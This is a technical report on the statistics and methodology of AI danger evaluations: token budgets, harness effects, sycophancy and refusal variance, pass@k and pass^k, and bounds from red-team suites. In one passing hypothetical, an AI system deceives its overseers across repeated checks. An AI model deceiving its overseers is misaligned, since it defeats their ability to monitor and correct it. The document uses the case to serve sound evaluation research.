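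A fixed token cap also distorts estimates of progress. AISI had earlier estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that cyber time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. This is because newer models make better use of a large budget, so the cap lowers their scores more than those of older models.

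Low budget caps have only recently become a problem. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, explains that extra budget used to make little difference because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Models from November 2025 onwards could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A cap that was reasonable for an older model may therefore hide much of what its successor can do.

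AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed in 5% of runs with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the threshold were 20%, the model would be below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. This is very high at small budgets, because almost no runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as runs that have already gone wrong use more tokens. The budget at which it is lowest is a good estimate of what a thrifty attacker would spend. That budget is less suitable for ruling out a danger, because a well-funded attacker may be willing to pay ten times the lowest cost per success for a few more successes. For that purpose, the budget should extend to the point where the success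 rate stops rising, or to the most that the actor in the threat model could afford.

### How much the harness changes the score

The clearest evidence of a large harness effect comes from a test of everyday assistant work. Starace compared three harnesses, each with the same five models, on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that can require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace planned for each combination of harness and model to attempt every question three times.

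The ReAct harness had the model alternate between thinking and using tools. The planner-actor-rater harness divided the work into three roles, one of which reviewed progress and could request revisions. The planner-then-executor harness had the model write a complete plan without tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

On the harder of the two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a gap of 28 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst harness was only 6 points. Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on the harder questions, whereas Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness.

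The 28-point figure excludes runs disrupted by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, which mostly affected the two more elaborate harnesses. If the excluded runs count as failures, the gap for Opus is 14 points. ReAct also had different tools. It had a full web browser instead of simple web search, and it had no text editor. Some of the gap may therefore come from the tools rather than from how the harness organised the work.

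A much larger study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), seems to point the other way. Gringras collected 62,808 responses from six models and analysed 60,112 of them. He compared asking the model directly with using three harnesses, on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with the user. Averaged over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of responses to direct questions were safe or correct, compared with 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with a harness in which a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. Both differences were within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible.

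The remaining harness, map-reduce, lowered the rate to 68.6%. It breaks a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the model and then combines the answers. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the harness usually failed to pass the answer options to the separate calls. On 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe or correct answers when asked directly and 157 with map-reduce. When Gringras put the options back, Opus gave 186. This recovered about 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none of it for Llama 4.

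To compare question formats, Gringras used a modified harness that sent the entire question to every call. On multiple-choice questions, the harness and direct questioning each produced 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100. On open-ended questions, the harness produced 837 and direct questioning 843. This shows that splitting the work between several calls does little harm when each call sees the whole question. Starace summarises the study more broadly, as finding that harness effects on measured safety are small once the question format stays constant. But the study doesn't establish that the original map-reduce harness would be harmless in a constant format, because that harness changes what the model sees.

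In an earlier web summary, Gringras attributed 40% to 89% of the map-reduce loss to the disrupted format. The current version of the paper no longer divides the loss between format and reasoning, because restoring the answer options also changed the instructions. It also cautions that the effect of format, between 5 and 20 points on most of the benchmarks, includes a difference in scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones.

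The small averages also hide large effects in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The critic harness, which kept the answer options, reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions whose answer was in the text. It slightly improved accuracy on questions the text didn't answer, where the correct response is that nobody can tell. The critic was told to look for bias, and in a separate experiment all six models did worse on the bias benchmark when Gringras gave them aggressive instructions of that kind.

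Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from what they measured. Many GAIA questions are impossible without tools, so the harness affects whether the model can answer them at all. In Gringras's study, the models could answer the questions in a single reply, and the ReAct harness offered only a calculator, a text search of the question and a scratchpad. Only about a quarter of the ReAct responses used any of these tools. An averaged result from such questions is weak evidence that a harness will make little difference to a cyberattack, which takes many steps and depends on tools.

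According to both studies, a harness's effect on one model is not a safe guide to its effect on another. Neither study varied the harness on a test of dangerous capability, and AISI could not separate the effect of the harness from that of the model in its cyber results. The size of the harness effect on such tests is therefore uncertain, but it is probably closer to the GAIA result.

### The cost of testing everything

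Testing every configuration can take tens of thousands of runs. Suppose an evaluator wants to cover two safeguard settings, three harnesses, three compute budgets and four sets of tools, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 configurations. With 50 tasks and 10 runs of each task, each configuration takes 500 runs, and all 72 take 36,000.

AISI reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, and that the most expensive cost less than $60. At $10 each, 36,000 runs would cost $360,000, though the actual figure would be somewhat lower because two of the three budgets are smaller. But the list includes only one checkpoint and one reasoning setting, and adding more of either would multiply the number of runs. Testing three reasoning levels would require 108,000 runs.

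The evaluator can save a lot of money by using the same runs to measure success at every budget. If a run has a limit of 50 million tokens and succeeds after 8 million, it counts as a success at 10 million and a failure at 5 million. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves from complete runs this way. This leaves 24 configurations, which require 12,000 runs and cost about $120,000. The method works as long as the system has no information about its budget. Otherwise, it may adjust its token use to fit the budget, and a long run cut short is no longer equivalent to a run with a small budget.

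Even so, $120,000 for one characteristic of one checkpoint is a lot, particularly for an outside evaluator who may have only a short time with the model.

### Testing only the strongest configuration

Evaluators usually test only the strongest configuration that an attacker could plausibly use. They reason that if this configuration cannot do a task, no weaker one can. The argument is valid only if the chosen configuration does at least as well as every other on every task that matters, not just on average.

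Take an attack that has two requirements, finding a software flaw and then moving between machines. Suppose the evaluator considers a system able to meet a requirement if it succeeds in at least 25% of runs. These are made-up results for one model with two harnesses:

| | Finding a flaw | Moving between machines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness A | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Harness B | 30% | 40% | 35% |

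Harness A is stronger on average, but an evaluator who tests only A finds that the system can't move between machines and rules out the attack. With harness B, the same model meets both requirements for the attack. An attacker could do even better by using A for the first step and B for the second.

Similar reversals occur in real results. In Starace's comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the harder questions with the planner-then-executor harness, scoring 86%. With the same harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 23% on the easier questions, by far its worst result on them. An evaluator who had chosen a harness from the Gemini results would have badly underestimated Haiku.

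The best way to spend a budget also depends on the problem, since some problems need one long, uninterrupted effort and others benefit from fresh starts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from 42% with one long run to 61% with ten shorter ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with the ten shorter runs.

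Choosing the newest model doesn't avoid the problem either. AISI found that newer models were better on average but did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

The shortcut is more reliable for settings that have a natural order. A larger budget can't lower a score that counts any success during the run, but it can lower one that counts only the last answer. Removing safeguards will rarely make a system less able to do harm. An evaluator testing capability can therefore use the largest budget and switch the safeguards off. In the example above, this leaves three harnesses and four sets of tools, or 12 configurations and 6,000 runs. The evaluator then takes the best result for each requirement, not the best configuration overall. The highest of 12 scores is partly luck, so the evaluator should check it with a fresh set of runs.

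Testing only the most capable configuration doesn't work for tests of propensity, because that configuration may not be the worst behaved. An evaluator could not have predicted from the capabilities of Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 that map-reduce would make one more sycophantic and the other less so. Propensity tests have to use the configurations that people will deploy, with the safeguards on.

Even the best configuration an evaluator finds may fall short of what others find later. Small shortfalls in elicitation, the effort to bring out a system's best performance, can add up to a misleading result even when no single choice is bad. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with nine settings. If each preserves 95% of the system's capability and the losses are independent, only 63% remains (0.95⁹). Real settings aren't independent, and a larger budget may partly make up for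 a poor harness.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes this sentence and objects that the purpose of such evaluations is to find an upper bound. Both are right. If a developer needs to know that a system succeeds in fewer than 20% of runs, a test showing that it succeeds in at least 5% does not establish that.

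However much elicitation a developer does, the result remains a lower bound, since someone may find a better method. But the developer can aim for a more limited conclusion. If a skilled team with access to the model without safeguards, several harnesses and 50 million tokens per run cannot complete an attack, then a lone criminal with a tenth of the resources probably can't either. This conclusion applies only to actors with fewer means than the evaluator, and only until methods improve. It provides little reassurance about a state, which may have more money, more time and better engineers than the evaluator.

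### What to record, and which changes void the result

Readers can reuse a result only if they know what produced it, and published research often omits this. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the full texts covering models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Only 18.4% of full texts gave the evaluation date. The researchers propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, for journals to enforce.

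The record of a danger test needs at least the following items. The right-hand column lists changes that would void a verdict of "not dangerous".

| Record | Change that voids the verdict |
|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint, and the date of the test | The developer trains the model further, or someone else fine-tunes it |
| Reasoning setting | Users gain access to a higher setting |
| Harness, with its code and instructions | A better harness becomes available |
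| Tools and network access | The system gains a tool that could supply a missing step |
| Safeguards on or off | The developer loosens them, or attackers find a way round them |
| Limits on tokens, turns, time and money, and any context compaction | The actor in the threat model can afford more |
| Number of attempts, feedback and scoring rule | The evaluator discovers that the scoring missed successes |

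The record should describe what the evaluator actually ran, which may differ from the plan. Gringras had to exclude 2,000 responses labelled as Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. A configuration error also limited the output in his harnesses to 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048. Starace had planned to run the GAIA comparison with reasoning on, but turned it off for every run because the pilot had shown that its cost was unpredictable. Both disclosed these changes, so readers can allow for them.

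The evaluator should record the scoring rule for a similar reason. Gringras found that replacing his model judge with a simple program that looks for key phrases of refusal would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. The evaluator should also keep the complete logs of each run, including the number of tokens at which it succeeded or stopped. Readers can then work out the score for any smaller budget without running the test again. The logs also show whether the model ended each failed run itself or ran out of tokens.

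A finding that a system is dangerous is more durable than a finding that it is not. If a system has broken into a well-defended network with one harness, a better harness will not remove that ability. New safeguards may reduce the risk, and the developer can test them without repeating the whole capability test. The finding about the underlying model still holds, and it matters again if the safeguards fail.

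Some of the changes in the table can happen without the developer doing anything. An outsider can publish a better harness, and falling prices can make a budget of 50 million tokens affordable to people who could not have paid for it a year earlier. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that better harnesses may call for new safeguards even if the model's capabilities stay the same. A developer who waits for the next model before testing again would miss such a change. The verdict depends on assumptions about the largest budget and the best harness an attacker could have, so the record should state both. Someone can then notice when either assumption is out of date.

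## Deciding how many tasks and repeated runs are needed

An evaluator can repeat a test with exactly the same configuration and still get a different score. Part of the variation comes from the system, part from the choice of tasks and part from whoever marks the answers. Extra runs mainly reduce the part that comes from the system, so the evaluator should find out which part is largest before adding more runs.

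### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score for every candidate token, and the software divides the scores by a number called the temperature, converts the results into probabilities, and picks a token at random using those probabilities. If two candidates have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, they have about 69% and 31% at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token. The random seed is the number that starts the software's random-number generator. The software makes the same picks if the seed and everything else are identical.

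Outputs can vary even at temperature zero. Graphics processors round their arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order can change with the other requests they are processing. When two candidates for the next token are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen gave models each prompt five times at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. Larsen considers rounding the likely cause.

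In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. Doing so changes the system under test and can increase the variance between questions. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the questions. At temperature zero, it is always right on the questions where its chance was above 50% and always wrong on the rest. Repeated runs now agree, but the variance between questions has tripled, and more repeats cannot reduce it.

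The choice of tasks affects a system's score even if the system always answers a given question the same way. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52. A different set of 100 questions could easily have reversed their order, even if neither model's answers varied between runs.

Results also vary with the grader. Refusal tests often produce too many answers for people to read, so another model labels them. Larsen had two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 responses as refusing, partly complying or complying. Their labels matched for 89.1% of the responses, but Haiku labelled 8.3% as complying and Llama only 5.6%. If the danger threshold were a compliance rate of 7%, the verdict would depend on which model did the grading, however many runs the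 evaluator did.

Haiku also sometimes labelled identical answers differently. Larsen checked the prompts to which a model had given five identical answers at temperature zero, and found inconsistent labels on 9 of 154 prompts for Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Repeats average out a grader's inconsistency but not its strictness. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the more general point that averaging reduces the variation due to tasks, repeats and prompt wording, but not the effect of the scoring method. Evaluators should therefore show how the result changes with a different scoring method.

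The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of governments. Its guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026), recommends checking automated scores against human judgment on a representative sample. Grading is much less of a problem in capture-the-flag tasks, because a program can check whether the system found the hidden text.

### Two studies of repeated refusal tests

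Larsen's main experiment used four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts under 20 settings (four temperatures with five seeds each). The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model.

The share of prompts whose label changes at least once grows with the number of runs. A prompt that gets an unusual label in only 2% of runs has a 33% chance of getting one at least once in 20 runs. Larsen's average share of 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that a single run gives the wrong label on a quarter of prompts. Many of the changes were between refusing and partly complying, and when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share fell to 11.4%.

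A more useful figure is how often a single run agrees with the majority result of many runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model Larsen analysed this way, a single run agreed with the majority of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. Larsen also compared single runs with the majority of five runs at the same temperature, and found that they agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures slightly overstate agreement, because the single run is one of the five.

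The disagreements were concentrated in a few subjects. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. By this measure, 89.3% of the 112 prompts about copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. An evaluator interested in one kind of request therefore can't rely on an error rate for the whole set.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, used many more runs per prompt. In the first phase, one small model, Gemma 3N, answered each prompt 100 times at each temperature. The model failed, for example by giving a harmful answer, in about 5.5% of runs at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1.

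The second phase compared four models, including GPT-4o, on about 225 prompts. Broadwater first imitated an ordinary benchmark by running each prompt three times on each model at temperature zero. Three models failed in roughly 7% to 11% of runs, and the fourth failed in 31.9%. For 81.7% of model-prompt pairs, none of the three runs failed.

Broadwater then ran the same prompts 100 times each at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Some models with similar benchmark scores now had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two, and some changed rank. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after about 20 to 50 runs.

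Broadwater concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk, which is a fair description of what happens with single prompts but not with the average failure rate across all prompts. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will show no failures in three runs 86% of the time, but in 100 runs only 0.6% of the time. Using three runs per prompt can make the average too high or too low, but it doesn't bias it in either direction.

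The changes in rank may have other causes. The deeper test included higher temperatures, and Broadwater cautions that the two tests used different metrics. One scored prompts, and the other scored individual runs. The differences are also hard to assess because the text doesn't give each model's failure rate in the deeper test.

Both studies mainly measure refusal, which is a propensity, so their numbers of runs don't apply to tests of capability. Neither paper names a journal or conference that accepted it, so both may not have been peer reviewed. Larsen notes that larger models may be more or less stable than the small ones in the study.

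### More tasks or more runs

For an average score, a simple formula shows how much extra tasks and extra runs each help. Suppose the evaluator draws m tasks at random from a large population of similar tasks and gives each one k independent runs. The variance of the average score is then

Var = B/m + W/(mk)

B is the variance between tasks, which measures how much their true success rates differ. W is the average variance within tasks, which measures how much the outcome varies when the system repeats the same task. A task with success rate p has a within-task variance of p(1 − p), and W averages this over all tasks. Miller derives the formula from the law of total variance, a standard result in statistics.

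Adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding runs per task reduces only the second. For example, suppose a system succeeds in 85% of runs on half the tasks and 15% of runs on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, and every task's rate is 35 percentage points from that average, so B = 0.35² = 0.1225. W is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. With 50 tasks and 10 runs of each, the variance is 0.1225/50 + 0.1275/500, or about 0.0027. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 5.2 percentage points.

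| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.8 |
| 250 | 2 | 500 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 |

Even an unlimited number of runs on the same 50 tasks would leave a standard error of 4.9 points. A standard error that large can easily affect a verdict, because a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the system scores 56%. With 500 tasks run once each, the interval is about 52% to 60%, entirely above the threshold. With 50 tasks run ten times each, it is about 46% to 66%, so the evaluator can't tell whether the system is above the threshold.

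A common mistake is to treat 500 runs on 50 tasks as 500 independent results. This gives a standard error of 2.2 points when the correct figure is 5.2. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this mistake in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by giving 16 models five runs at each of 99 recent programming problems, under two versions of the instructions. Treating the runs as independent made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been. With the correct intervals, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

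The correct interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US standards institute, distinguishes between "benchmark accuracy", performance on exactly the tasks in the test, and "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar tasks. If the evaluator cares only about the 50 tasks in the example, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, so the first term of the formula disappears and the standard error is 1.6 points. A danger test almost always needs the wider claim, because an attacker won't stick to the evaluator's tasks.

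### Tasks that resemble one another

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws. If they come in groups, the number of groups matters more than the number of tasks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) shows this with GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark that produces many variants of each problem from a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.24 points when they came from only 10. The variants of a template were so similar that each new one added little information.

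Miller found the same problem in DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The correct standard error was about three times the one he got by treating the questions as independent. A set of 50 cyber tasks could have the same weakness if the evaluator built them all on five pieces of vulnerable software. The remedy is to group tasks that share a passage or piece of software, calculate the standard error from those groups, and spend money on new groups rather than on more variants.

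### When repeats are worth paying for

The table makes repeated runs look wasteful, but it counts only the runs. Writing and checking a new cyber task may cost far more than running an old one. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs per task that produces the smallest error for a given budget:

k = √((W/B) × (cost of a task / cost of a run))

If a new task costs $1,000 and a run costs $10, the best number of runs per task for the same system as before is about ten. With $55,000, the evaluator can buy 50 tasks with 10 runs each, for a standard error of 5.2 points. With one run per task, the same budget covers only 54 tasks, for a standard error of 6.8 points. The exact number of runs doesn't matter much, since five per task would give an error of about 5.3 points for the same money.

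The evaluator can estimate B and W for this calculation from a small pilot with two runs per task. W is half the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree. In the example, the runs would disagree on about 25.5% of tasks, so W is 0.1275. When runs can only succeed or fail, B and W add up to the average success rate multiplied by one minus that rate. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so B is 0.1225. Zhou and colleagues found that a pilot of two or three runs was enough for a reasonable estimate.

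Repeated runs help more when the system is inconsistent more often. In Zhou and colleagues' data, about 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by only 14%, compared with 30% in the example with success rates of 85% and 15%. The researchers used simple programming problems and a low temperature of 0.3, and they warn that other tests may behave differently. Results on long cyberattack tasks probably vary more between runs, because one bad early decision can ruin a run.

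The number of tasks, rather than the number of runs, clearly limits AISI's estimates of cyber time horizons. To estimate the uncertainty, AISI randomly resampled its tasks and the runs within each task 1,000 times, recalculating the time horizon each time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six in every run, so running them again would reveal almost nothing. AISI would need more long tasks, preferably harder ones.

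Repeated runs are more useful when the evaluator is comparing two similar systems. If both attempt the same tasks, a set that happens to be easy raises both scores, so the effect largely cancels in the difference between them. Most of the remaining uncertainty usually comes from variation between runs. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error of the difference as variation between runs.

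Wang gives another example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems and the evaluator treats their results as unrelated, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If the evaluator compares the results problem by problem and averages over repeated runs, 2 to 4 percentage points are enough. A developer checking whether a new checkpoint is more dangerous than the last should therefore use the same tasks for both and run each task several times.

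### When one run per task is enough

One run per task is enough when the claim is about an average over many independent tasks and new tasks are easy to create. With 500 tasks, lucky successes and unlucky failures roughly cancel out. The evaluator doesn't need repeated runs to calculate the standard error, because the spread of results across tasks already includes the variation between runs.

A claim about a particular task, such as how often a system can take over one simulated network, needs many runs of that task. Averaging over other tasks doesn't help. Even if every run fails, the system's true success rate may be low rather than zero.

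One run per task also can't show whether a system always fails on the same tasks. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports a Princeton study of 14 models that ran each task five times to measure this consistency. If the failures are predictable, the people who deploy the system can learn which tasks not to give it, but an attacker can also learn which tasks it always succeeds at and choose those.

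### Three completions in ten against six in ten

A small number of runs can establish little about one task, as AISI's results on The Last Ones, a simulated attack, show. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. AISI describes the newer checkpoint's cyber results as stronger.

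The completion rate doubled from 3 in 10 runs to 6 in 10, but both rates are very uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is about 7% to 65%. If the true success rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, as would three or fewer if the true rate were 65%. The interval for 6 successes in 10 is about 26% to 88%, so the two intervals overlap between 26% and 65%.

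With so few runs, an evaluator should use exact confidence intervals. The usual shortcut, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, would give about 2% to 58% for the first checkpoint, which is too low at both ends. Bowyer and colleagues showed in 2025 that such shortcuts fail on small benchmarks, as Zhou and colleagues note.

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether two rates differ, so it is better to compare the rates directly. Fisher's exact test takes the total of 9 completions in 20 runs and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the checkpoints at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 if both had the same success rate. This would happen about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37), so these counts are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better at this attack.

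They are also weak evidence that it isn't. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, comparing ten runs of each checkpoint would produce a p-value below 0.05 only about 12% of the time. AISI would need between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. Each run can use 100 million tokens, so this would take a lot of computation.

The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one never did. Even if the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, this difference would be weak evidence by itself, with a p-value of about 0.21. But two independent results in the same direction are more convincing than either alone, and a real improvement is the most likely explanation.

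The number of steps completed also gives information that a count of successes leaves out. The first checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that round of tests, averaged 16. A run that reaches step 31 and one that stops at step 2 both count as failures, though they suggest very different levels of skill. Comparing average steps will often require fewer runs than comparing success rates, although it measures something slightly different.

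The two checkpoints could still get different verdicts. Suppose the danger threshold is a 20% success rate on this attack. The newer checkpoint's whole interval is above 20%, so the evaluator can class it as dangerous with reasonable confidence. The earlier checkpoint's interval includes 20%, so its verdict is uncertain. This difference doesn't show that the newer checkpoint is more dangerous, because the evaluator may simply have stronger evidence about it.

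GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint each completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but their true success rates could be far apart. All of these intervals also apply only to The Last Ones. A thousand runs would give a precise success rate for that network but wouldn't show how the system would do on a different one.

### pass@k and pass^k

The average success rate isn't always the right measure, because some attackers can try repeatedly and others can't afford a single failure. Two statistics deal with these cases: pass@k, which Meta uses with k = 10, and pass^k. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

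pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and

pass^k = pᵏ

is the probability that all k runs succeed.

An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate both statistics from recorded runs. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard estimator for pass@k, from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. For c successes in n runs, it is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs that contain at least one success.

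The same set of runs can make a system look very capable or almost harmless, depending on whether the results are reported as pass@k or pass^k. Suppose 3 of 10 runs succeed and k = 3. There are 120 possible groups of three runs, and 35 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. Only one group contains only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 1/120, or about 0.8%.

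Substituting 30% for p in the formulas would give a pass@3 of 66% and a pass^3 of 2.7% instead. These figures are biased because 30% is an estimate, and its errors don't cancel out once the formulas raise it to a power. With only ten runs, the bias matters much less than the uncertainty. The interval of 7% to 65% for p corresponds to a pass@3 between 19% and 96%, and a pass^3 between 0.03% and 28%.

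The evaluator should choose the statistic according to what a failed attempt costs the attacker:

| Threat | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Someone repeats a harmful request until the model complies | pass@k |
| An attacker tests an exploit on a private copy of the software | pass@k |
| An intruder has one chance, because a failure would alert the defenders | The success rate of a single run |
| A system must deceive its overseers on many separate occasions | pass^k |

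For pass@k, k should be the number of attempts the attacker can make. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success, and a novice with twenty laboratory protocols may be unable to tell which ones work. For pass^k, k is the number of times in a row the system has to succeed. A system that deceives its overseers in 90% of checks would get through twenty independent checks only about 12% of the time.

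Pass@k and pass^k can measure the same safeguard. A developer who wants a model to refuse all k harmful requests should measure the pass^k of refusals, which equals one minus the pass@k of harmful answers.

When there are several tasks, the evaluator should calculate the statistic for each task and then average the results. Starting from the overall success rate can be badly misleading, as the earlier pair of systems with a 30% success rate shows:

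| | Succeeds 30% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on 30% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 30% | 30% |
| pass@3 | 66% | 30% |
| pass^3 | 2.7% | 30% |

The standard estimator of pass@k needs at least k runs of each task, and preferably many more, because with exactly k runs the estimate for each task can only be 0% or 100%.

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, but real attackers have good reason to learn from each failure. They can read the error message, change the instructions and try again with a better chance of success. A pass@20 from twenty identical runs may therefore greatly understate the danger of twenty such attempts. If the evaluator expects attackers to learn in this way, each run should include the retries and feedback they would have, and the evaluator should repeat that whole sequence several times.

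## Interpreting a result of zero and estimating rare outcomes

When a system fails in every run, the number of runs determines how high its true success rate could still be. The calculation is the same for successful attacks and harmful answers.

### What a result of zero rules out

If an event happens in each run with probability p, a single run passes without it with probability 1 − p. When the runs are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the chance of seeing no event in n runs is

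(1 − p)ⁿ

An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one event needs at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) independent runs, where p is the probability of the event in each run.

| True rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event | Chance that 520 runs show nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 59 | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |

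The formula can also be solved for the rate. If n runs produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest rate at which zero events would still have at least a 5% chance. For large n this is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 100 runs it gives 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%. For ten runs it gives 30%, but the exact bound is 26%, so the exact formula is better for small tests.

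Ten failures in ten attempts on a simulated network don't rule out a success rate of 20%. The evaluator would need 14 failures in a row to rule it out with 95% confidence.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular system is below the bound. That probability also depends on how likely a high rate seemed before the test. When an evaluator calculates many bounds, some will be wrong. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, sampled 256 responses to each of several hundred mathematics questions. If none was correct, they concluded with 95% confidence that the model's success rate on that question was below about 1.2%. But if the true rate were 1.2% on each of 100 questions, about five would still show no correct answer.

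### Which harms an existing test suite can rule out

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight published test suites. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts has a 73.1% chance of giving none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a 59.4% chance on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, and a 12.2% chance on the largest suite, which has 2,100 questions. If a developer sees no harmful answers on AdvBench, the true rate for such prompts could still be as high as 0.57%.

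Kaur doesn't dismiss these suites, because seven of the eight are large enough to detect a harm rate of 1%. A suite needs only 299 prompts to keep the chance of missing harm at that rate below 5%.

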